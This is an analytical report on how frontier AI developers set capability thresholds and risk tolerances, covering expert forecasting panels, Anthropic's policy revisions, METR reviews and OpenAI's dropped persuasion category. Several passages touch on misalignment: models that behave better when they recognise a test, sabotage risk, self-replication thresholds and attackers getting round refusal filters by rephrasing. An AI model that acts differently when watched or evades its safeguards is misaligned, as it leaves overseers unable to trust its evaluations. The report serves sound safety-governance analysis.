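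The panels contained different mixes of people, which may explain some of the difference, and some members of the second panel may not have known about the virology result. The first panel's question could also have raised its answer. Suppose an expert expects AI to match the best virologists in 2032, and the researchers ask her to assume that it does so by early 2026. She will conclude that AI is improving much faster than she thought, and will expect the models of 2028 to be far more dangerous in other ways too. Her estimate then reflects both the virology skill and her revised view of AI progress, but a developer setting a threshold needs to know the effect of the skill alone.

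Researchers could ask experts to hold everything else fixed, or ask them again once the capability arrives. Parry and colleagues did something similar three months after their first survey, when 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%, even though the result was so surprising.

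Their answers about future trials show why it moved so little. If a repeat of the trial found success rising fivefold, from 5% to 25%, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. So they thought such a rise would make an outbreak only about twice as likely, presumably because an attacker faces other obstacles. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Forecasts of slow progress on the virology test have already been wrong once, so a developer should not rely on these forecasts of the trial.

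The cyber panel's assumptions also became outdated quickly. In the evaluations that Murray and colleagues cited, models could reliably solve only Cybench tasks that had taken the fastest human team about half an hour or less. In February 2026, less than a year after the study appeared, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of nearly 100% on Cybench. By the panel's estimates, criminals with such a model would have a 40% to 65% chance of success. But Anthropic gave the model 30 attempts at each task, so whether the panel's figure applies depends on whether "can solve" means once in 30 tries or nearly every time, a distinction the participants had asked about.

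### How far apart are they, and do their reasons explain it?

Median estimates leave out most of the disagreement. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak at 1 in 20,000 or lower, and another quarter put it at least 200 times higher, at 1 in 100 or more.

Selecting the experts who scored best did little to reduce the disagreement. The researchers used 12 questions with known answers, similar to the seed questions in Cooke's method, to pick out the 15 people who did best. This group's median estimate was a little lower, at 0.18%, but the middle half of its estimates still spanned a factor of more than 70. People who are good at predicting laboratory results can still disagree widely about how many people want to start an epidemic.

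The forecasts moved much closer together in the second survey. By then the forecasters had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from evidence and how much from a wish to stay near the group.

A single expert's uncertainty can be almost as wide as the disagreement within a panel. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance of an epidemic in the main AI scenario. If the tolerance is 1%, that range runs from well below the limit to far above it.

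A developer would also want to know whether experts disagree about the starting risk or about how much AI adds to it. Two experts might put the risk without AI at 0.01% and 1% but agree that a new capability would triple it. They could then agree on a threshold that limits the proportional increase, even if they disagreed about whether the total risk is acceptable. The developer would need each expert's estimates both with and without AI, because separate medians for the two situations do not show how much each expert thinks AI adds.

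Written rationales explain some of the disagreement. Murray and colleagues published the experts' comments next to their estimates, and group A's comments are informative. One expert thought that a task showed advanced skill under realistic constraints. Another raised an estimate for the same task while admitting to not following every step. But group B's members wrote only two comments on the first four tasks, so readers depend on the researchers' summary of what that group said aloud. One member lowered an estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion without giving a reason, so readers cannot tell whether the expert heard a good argument or had misunderstood the question.

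The organisers of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants asked for written reasons on most subjects, but not on catastrophic risks from pathogens. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, they worried that discussing the reasons would itself produce hazardous information. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves readers without an explanation where they most need one. A compromise would be to publish the type of reason, such as "novices lack laboratory skills" or "few people would try", without the technical details.

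### When a developer surveys its own staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. At the time, the threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even with the tool improvements they expected soon. Anthropic had also run an internal survey for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

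In the survey, 16 people judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate summary, which is that 15 people chose the lowest option after follow-up and one of the five never directly answered the question.

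Following up with participants was reasonable, since SaferAI's researchers also found misunderstandings that way. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a more capable model. The process could therefore correct mistakes that made the model look too capable, but it would have missed anyone who misread the question and wrongly chose the lowest option. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure in them.

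The answer options were a bigger problem, because the lowest one was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could do the job, Anthropic could have reported the same result. The original answers also suggest a real possibility that it could. Five employees originally chose higher options. If those options meant a chance of at least 50%, the average across all 16 was at least about 16%, even if the other eleven thought the chance was zero.

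METR also objected to the wording, because the main question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents could see what answer the company expected. METR recommended using more neutral wording, surveying more people, and either letting respondents enter any percentage or adding an option such as "<1%". Based on its earlier experiments with software developers, it also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work.

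METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a whole field. (Anthropic could veto METR's review, but METR published it without redactions.) So Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but the survey contributed little to it.

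Anthropic's employees are an obvious group to ask because they use the models every day and know what a junior researcher does. But Anthropic wants to release the model, and the survey began by telling employees that their answers were one of the main inputs to the decision. Designers of earthquake studies try to keep that sort of information from their evaluators. Anthropic could have asked outside researchers who had used the model for a few weeks the same question and compared the answers.

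The figure of 0 out of 16 also leaves out a disagreement among the employees about how much the software around the model could improve it. Anthropic notes that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already meet the threshold with sufficiently powerful software. In one test, an experimental setup more than doubled the model's performance. A useful survey would have asked about the effect of such software directly. Anthropic's current threshold depends on the pace of AI progress instead, so a new survey would need different questions.

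### Has any developer used these results?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it set or changed a threshold because of one of these outside studies. There also seems to be no published study in which a panel directly said where a threshold should be. The studies provide useful estimates of the risk at capability levels the researchers picked, but others must still decide which level should be the threshold.

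Larger panels have answered broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts joined a Delphi survey, and 214 completed all three rounds. They estimated how severe the harm from each type of AI risk would be over five years, and who should be responsible for reducing it. Their answers could help a company decide which risks its framework should cover, but the risk categories are too broad to show what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards.

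SaferAI suspects that some developers make numerical estimates privately, and suggests in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that they may not share them because the numbers "seem unserious". It also describes a conversation its staff have often had. One person thinks a threshold is too lax because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at 5% and considers this acceptable. They then disagree about how much risk to accept, which a better estimate of the probability wouldn't settle.

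Anthropic uses the virology test from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, but with a different threshold, the average expert's score of 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. The institute's estimate of a 1.5% yearly risk is for models that match the best team of virologists, so it doesn't directly apply to a model that only beats the average expert. Anthropic also admits that it isn't sure how the help it measures in tests translates into real-world help, and relies on its own probabilistic model for that.

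The clearest case of experts influencing a number comes from a different biological test. Anthropic asks people with PhD-level expertise to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders count critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic used to treat an average below 4.5 failures among people helped by the model as an important warning sign. After "consultation with experts", it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model now has to be considerably more helpful to trigger the warning. Anthropic says the new figure better reflects the problems people face when carrying out a complex protocol in the physical world.

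The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. However, a later model whose users averaged three failures would have triggered the old warning but not the new one. In explaining the change, Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the experts preferred the old figure.

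## Can expert judgement show that a threshold keeps risk below tolerance?

In lowering its warning level from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, Anthropic did not say how much risk either figure allows. A company that wants to show that its threshold keeps risk within a tolerance has to defend five premises:

1. The company has stated how much risk it will tolerate.
2. Its scenarios cover most of the ways its model could cause the harm.
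3. Experts have estimated each step of those scenarios well enough.
4. The company will notice in time when a model reaches the threshold.
5. The safeguards will then work as well as the company assumed.

If all five hold and the estimates add up to less than the tolerance, the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) is acceptable by the company's own standard. If any of the five fails, the company hasn't shown that the risk is acceptable, though it may be.

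### An example with numbers

In this invented example, a company will accept an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that its model leads to an attack with thousands of deaths. Experts expect five groups to attempt such an attack each year. Without safeguards, the model would make each attempt 3 in 10,000 likelier to succeed, and the company believes its safeguards remove 90% of that gain. The added risk is

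$$5 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} \times (1 - 0.9) = \frac{1.5}{10{,}000}$$

a year, which is 50% over the tolerance.

But 3 in 10,000 is only the panel's middle estimate. If the experts' estimates of the gain run from 1 to 9 in 10,000, the added risk runs from 0.5 to 4.5 in 10,000, or from half the tolerance to 4.5 times the tolerance. The panel therefore hasn't shown whether the risk is acceptable. Even this ninefold range is narrow compared with the 200-fold gaps among Parry and colleagues' forecasters.

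With better safeguards, the whole panel could agree that the risk was below the tolerance despite disagreeing ninefold about the model. If the safeguards removed 99% of the gain, the results would range from 0.05 to 0.45 in 10,000. The safeguards would have to remove about 98% to satisfy even the most worried expert.

Expert judgement can show whether risk is below tolerance when every credible estimate falls on the same side of that limit. It is much less helpful near the limit, and a capability threshold is supposed to mark the point where risk reaches the limit. A company that uses its panel's middle estimate to set the threshold exactly at that point should expect some of its experts to think the threshold is too high.

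A company setting a tolerance also has to specify how sure it must be that the risk is below the limit. A company that wants its best estimate to be below 1 in 10,000 accepts more risk than one that wants to be 95% sure of staying below that figure. In the example, the second company would need to take the expert who said 9 much more seriously.

### Have companies stated a tolerance?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% means that the framework doesn't mention the topic, and 50% means that it covers the topic moderately well but with important gaps. One researcher scored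 most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores that bear most directly on tolerance were:

| What the framework should do | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Define a risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% | Below 10% |
| Seek outside guidance on the tolerance | Google DeepMind 10% | Almost all 0% |
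| Show that its pairs of capability and safeguard thresholds keep risk below the tolerance | Google DeepMind 50%, OpenAI and Meta 25% | Six of the twelve at 10% or lower |

None of the companies combined a severity of harm with a probability. For misuse, xAI specified more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it didn't say what probability of such an event would make it act. Google DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory. Its 10% score for outside guidance came from mentioning research and information from industry forums.

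Google DeepMind's 50% in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. The company explained why some models need strong security. For example, a thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to build more powerful ones. That is a good reason to protect the model, but it doesn't show how much risk remains once the protection is in place.

The study has limits. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company may do better or worse in practice than its framework suggests. They checked whether a commitment was present but didn't assess its quality. SaferAI also designed the ideal that it measured companies against, and it helped G42, which came third overall, write its framework. But the finding about tolerance doesn't depend much on the scoring, since a reader can check whether a framework contains a probability.

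Several of the frameworks are now out of date. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 and has revised the policy several times since, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Google replaced its framework in April 2026, and Meta has also published a newer one.

Companies could improve their frameworks by copying one another, but a framework that combined the best passages from all twelve would still score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can adopt the kinds of committees and audits that banks and power plants use, but that good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

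### Is a number falsely precise?

Many people distrust numerical tolerances because the risk estimates are so rough. A figure such as 1.5 in 10,000 looks like a measurement even when it comes from multiplying three guesses, and a company could quote it to a regulator without mentioning the range. A strict limit also gives the company a reason to estimate low. According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive not to declare that the company had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one could have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

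On the other side, Stelling and colleagues argue that every company has a tolerance whether or not it states one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it will accept. Outsiders can't easily examine an unwritten tolerance, and they can't tell when the company relaxes it. If the company in the example had not committed to 1 in 10,000, it could call a risk of 0.5 to 4.5 in 10,000 "low", and a year later call a risk four times as high "low" too.

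I would separate the tolerance from the estimate.

Someone has to choose the risk tolerance, so it can be exact even when nobody knows the actual risk precisely. In the same way, a speed limit can be exactly 50 even if some cars have poor speedometers. The risk estimate is uncertain, and a company can publish it as a range, along with the experts' reasons. Publishing the range and reasons does not remove the temptation to produce a low estimate, so someone outside the company still needs to check it.

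Words can also work if they are specific enough. A company might promise to hold back any model that most of its panel thinks would double a criminal group's chance of success. But readers who would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000, or only 1 in a million, can't tell from the word "low" whether the company has met their standard. Anthropic says its Risk Reports quantify risk, yet the main claims about misaligned models in its August *Risk Report* (2026) use phrases such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

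### Risks outside the scenarios

Suppose the company in the example improves its safeguards until the added risk from its scenario is 0.8 in 10,000. It now appears to be within its tolerance, but if the scenario accounts for only half of the risk of such an attack that the model adds, the total is 1.6 in 10,000, which is still over the limit. The company could allow for this by using only half its tolerance for the scenarios it knows about, but it would be guessing how much risk the other scenarios add.

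Companies rarely commit to looking for previously unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave nine of the twelve frameworks 0% for their processes for finding such risks, and none got more than 10%.

Companies also leave out risks they know about. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The company's new policy no longer covered radiological and nuclear weapons, and it dropped earlier references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. GovAI found no explanation in the policy but thought Anthropic might consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Both choices may be defensible, but the companies' statements about overall risk would not cover the same dangers.

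In the August report, Anthropic at least makes coverage an explicit part of its argument. One of the eight main claims in its case about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A critic can attack that claim by describing a route to catastrophe that Anthropic missed. Proving the claim is much harder, because experts can examine every route on a list without knowing how many are missing from it.

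### Errors that multiply

The panels in the previous section made large mistakes in both directions, and a risk calculation multiplies such mistakes together. Suppose the example really has ten attempts a year instead of five, the gain is 6 in 10,000 instead of 3, and the safeguards let through 20% of it instead of 10%. Each input was off by a factor of two, but the added risk is 12 in 10,000 instead of 1.5, which is eight times the estimate.

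Experts who underestimate AI progress may underestimate both how much a model helps attackers and how easily attackers will get around its safeguards. Both mistakes would make the risk estimate too low, whereas if the mistakes were unrelated, some would probably cancel out.

New evidence often arrives too late to help. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Those results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

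There is also a chance that the whole argument is wrong, for example because everyone has misunderstood how attackers would use the model. Suppose a company calculates a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, half its tolerance, and is 99% sure that its reasoning is sound. If the reasoning is unsound, the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.5}{10{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{100}{10{,}000} \approx \frac{1.5}{10{,}000}$$

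and most of it comes from the 1% chance of a mistake. A company with a tolerance this low must be extremely confident in its argument as well as its numbers, and it is hard to see how a panel could justify that much confidence about a new technology. With a tolerance of 1%, the same doubt would hardly matter.

### Noticing a threshold in time

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that ruling this out confidently for Claude Opus 4.6, the subject of the staff survey, required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, so that its case for safety did not rest entirely on the finding that the model was below the threshold.

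Anthropic later switched to a threshold based on the pace of AI progress, which has also been hard to judge. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

METR had been given unusual access to Anthropic's internal data.

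Even so, METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so the range extends well to either side of it, much like the risk estimates in the invented example. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold.

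*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes two conclusions that Anthropic published about the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned share sale, it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

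Declaring a threshold met because of what is coming is how an early warning should work. However, if METR's suspicion about the July models is right, the warning came almost four months late. Outside experts might not have warned sooner, because according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up research this much.

### What a 90% safeguard does

In the example, the safeguards remove 90% of the help that attackers get from the model. A company can't measure this directly, so it might test its filter on harmful requests and find that the filter blocks 90% of them. That block rate doesn't measure how much help attackers still get. If an attacker tries ten phrasings of a request, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. The filter would then remove far less than 90% of the model's help, unless the company spotted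 the repeated attempts and closed the account.

Someone who steals the model's weights can also run the model without filters. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this in a given year, and that all five groups then get the model's full help. The added risk would be 15 in 10,000 with a theft and 1.5 in 10,000 without one, for an average of about 2.9, nearly double the estimate without theft. Companies also can't eliminate this risk on their own. Anthropic cites a RAND report according to which the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

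No company in the study by Stelling and colleagues set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past the model's refusals. None proved that its safeguards were sufficient. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside verification of them, and both left it to their own discretion. Experts who estimate residual risk therefore have to guess how well the safeguards will work, although safeguard performance is one of the few inputs that a company could test thoroughly before release.

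### Safety margins

Engineers deal with uncertainty by building a bridge to carry much more than the heaviest load they expect. An AI developer can similarly set its threshold well below the capability it considers dangerous. Stelling and colleagues recommend such margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

In the example, the added risk reaches the tolerance when the model's gain per attempt is 2 in 10,000. The most worried expert's estimate was three times the middle one, so the company should act when the middle estimate reaches about 0.67 in 10,000. It also has to allow for progress between tests. If the gain doubles every four months and the company tests every six months, the gain could grow 2.8 times before the next test. That lowers the threshold to about 0.24 in 10,000, roughly an eighth of the level at which the added risk reaches the tolerance.

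Such a margin requires the company to restrict models that may be harmless, and legitimate researchers may lose access to useful help. Safeguards also have running costs. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra adds about 20% in computing overhead.

To choose the right margin, a company also needs to know how fast its models are improving. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough predictions. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also requires a larger margin.

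Companies can avoid some of these calculations by acting whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did with some of its own models. But Anthropic found that saying "we can't rule it out" does little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

### Anthropic's move to case-by-case arguments

Under its original policy, Anthropic tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels, which were preset packages of safeguards. It described the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to define them later. It also implied that it would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

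Two weeks after its admission about subjective assessments, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0. It kept its existing protections and still has capability thresholds, but it no longer sets out safeguards for several levels ahead or implies that it will pause. In each Risk Report, it now argues for an assessment of overall risk based on how its models' capabilities, the threat models and the current safeguards fit together.

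Anthropic gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so they were unlikely to require the same safeguards of everyone. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for the higher levels alone. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

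Critics objected most strongly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the new policy is basically built on flexibility. GovAI worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. It also pointed out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

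GovAI's overall view of Anthropic's new policy became more favourable on closer reading. If Anthropic had kept the promise to pause, it would have had to fall behind its competitors or use an escape clause in the old policy, which let it relax its safeguards if others lacked similar ones. Using the clause would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. GovAI preferred an openly weaker policy to a strong one that the company wouldn't follow.

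Anthropic's reasons justify giving up safeguards that it couldn't specify or achieve, but not leaving the tolerance open. A case-by-case argument has an advantage over a preset level because experts can examine the actual model and its safeguards instead of imagining them years ahead. But if the company waits until the model is finished to decide what counts as "low" risk, it can fit the standard to the model. It could state a tolerance in advance and still argue each case on its merits.

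The August report shows how much such an argument can depend on judgement. Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its tests have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely. It supports this with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line of evidence alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

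Several moderate pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose experience with earlier models suggests a 10% chance of such misalignment, and each of the other three lines of evidence halves the odds. The chance then falls to about 1.4%. If all three would fail for the same reason, together they may halve the odds only once, which leaves the chance at about 5%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models behave better when they recognise a test. An expert reviewer should therefore ask how the pieces of evidence are related, as well as how convincing each one is.

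OpenAI is moving towards similar arguments for the training stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Still, if experts can examine the argument during training, they can object before the company has a finished model to release.

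## How are the reasons for a threshold recorded and disclosed?

A framework usually states the threshold and the promised safeguards but gives little of the reasoning, so anyone who wants to object to a threshold first has to look for the company's reasons in other documents. A change log explains revisions. A system card, the technical report released with a model, presents the evidence about that model. Some companies also publish reports on their overall risk, and separate documents to meet legal requirements.

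### Following Anthropic's paper trail

Anthropic's reasons are the easiest to trace because it keeps old versions of its policy online, several with the changes marked. It explains its current decisions in two kinds of document. A Risk Report covers the company's models and safeguards together, while a system card explains how one new model changes that analysis. Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has to publish an analysis of a newly released model only if it decides that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

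System cards can become less informative about a threshold when a model passes it. If Anthropic thinks its safeguards keep the risk from such a model low, it may give less detail about whether the model crossed the threshold. This saves effort, and the safeguards matter more at that point, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to judge whether the threshold was in the right place.

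Risk Reports have a longer list of required contents. Under its policy, Anthropic must describe:

- how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, and the threat model for each
- test results and other evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains from each threat, and the overall risk
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
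- how its safeguards have changed since the last report, and which of its published safety goals it missed

If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and defends its own models partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is a lot of information about a model. However, while Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed its thresholds, it doesn't have to explain why it set them where it did. A biologist could learn from a Risk Report that a model falls short of the biological threshold, and roughly why, without learning why Anthropic chose that threshold over a lower one.

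A reader would also have to read the legal documents. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and separate compliance frameworks deal with statutory definitions, such as California's. OpenAI similarly uses its governance framework for the law and its Preparedness Framework for its own decisions.

Important information can also appear in documents written for other audiences. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced in its November filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, after warning in an earlier version of the prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A prospectus is written for potential investors, so safety researchers might not think to look there.

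### What counts as a reason?

Anthropic's change log goes back to the first version of its policy, and some entries explain much more than others. In May 2025, the company narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen because someone found a general way around the filters than because someone stole the weights. It added that few employees would be able to steal them.

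Disclosing this reason lets a critic dispute it directly. She might argue, rightly or wrongly, that a company can repair its filters within days but can never get stolen weights back.

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company demoted this to a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. It explained that it now believed these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, would not require the stronger safeguards, but it did not explain what had changed its mind.

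The cause of the April 2026 change is clearer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set the threshold for automated research at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers, and twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning. On its updates page, it credited the readers and said the substance had not changed significantly, but in the policy's own change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

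She would also have missed a change to how Anthropic reviews its Risk Reports. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each draft. In the current policy, Anthropic promises only to seek comprehensive internal feedback, so it no longer has to keep the reviewers separate from the people who wrote the report. The closest entry in the change log, also from April, mentions revisions to "how we use internal feedback". I doubt many readers would guess from this that the word "separate" had been removed.

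### Anthropic's new threshold for novel weapons

On 26 May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic printed the old and new versions side by side, which makes the differences easy to find:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist |
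| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team |
| How much of the project | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it | Everything from design to dissemination |
| Damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | Not stated | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

The first row matters most. Suppose a model halves the time an experienced team needs to finish a weapons project, but the team still needs its leading specialist. That is surely significant help, so the model would probably have crossed the old threshold if the weapon was terrible enough, but it would not cross the new one.

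thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new version "strictly harder" to reach and therefore another weakening of the policy. He argued that a shortage of brilliant virologists is only one of many barriers that together protect us, and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-rank ones. He also doubted that a model has to help with the whole project to be dangerous. He could see why someone might hold Anthropic's view, and objected more to how the company described the change.

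"Strictly" is too strong, because the new threshold requires less damage. A model that could replace the specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross it, whereas the old threshold required something far worse. But thezvi is right that the new threshold is harder to cross for a model that helps a capable team without replacing anyone. This is probably the more common case, since a tool usually speeds up experts before it can replace them.

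Anthropic explained the change briefly in two places. Its updates page has only the line quoted earlier about better tracking the threat model. In the system card, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold" and said its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one.

That last claim is plausible. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model when it wrote the card, was below the old threshold because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. A model with those weaknesses could hardly replace a world-leading specialist. But the claim is about past models, and a threshold is mainly meant for future ones. A later model might give experts a great deal of help without replacing them, and it would then meet one version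 of the threshold but not the other.

Anthropic's own card contains a hint of this problem. The company thought Opus 4.8 would give limited help to people who could not already develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up people who were already experts. The old wording explicitly mentioned expert-backed teams that get significant help. Under the new wording, Anthropic can conclude that the model is below the threshold without resolving that uncertainty.

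Neither the change log nor the section of the card that explains the revision names an adviser, cites a study or mentions a dissenting view. Anthropic returned to the subject in less than a page of its August Risk Report.

Anthropic also first applied the change with little expert involvement. It ran only automated biological tests on Opus 4.8, because the model was weaker overall than Mythos Preview. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants. This was a reasonable way to save scarce time, but the company's conclusion under the new wording depended on work it had done under the old wording.

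### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk category alongside cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It barred the company from deploying a model whose persuasion score remained high after safeguards. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall because of its persuasion score. The company removed the category in April 2025.

OpenAI explained the removal with the five criteria mentioned earlier, under which a risk must be:

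1. plausible, with an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm
2. measurable, with tests that closely follow the potential for that harm
3. severe
4. net new, meaning that nobody could do the same thing at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021
5. instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or cannot repair it

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, and left it to other rules, such as its limits on political campaigning and lobbying.

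This is more of a reason than Anthropic gave in its May change log entry, since a reader can test persuasion against the five criteria. Persuasion seems measurable, as OpenAI had been measuring it. A case can be made that it is severe and has a plausible path to harm, because a propaganda campaign might change an election or help start a war. The last two criteria are harder to meet, because states could already run propaganda campaigns in 2021, though perhaps not so cheaply, and the damage usually builds up over months.

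But OpenAI's short explanation does not go through the criteria one by one, so readers have to guess which of them persuasion did not meet. The evidence that could change the decision depends on which criterion it was. A study showing that models persuade people far more cheaply than human campaigners would be relevant if persuasion failed the "net new" criterion, but would hardly matter if it failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" one.

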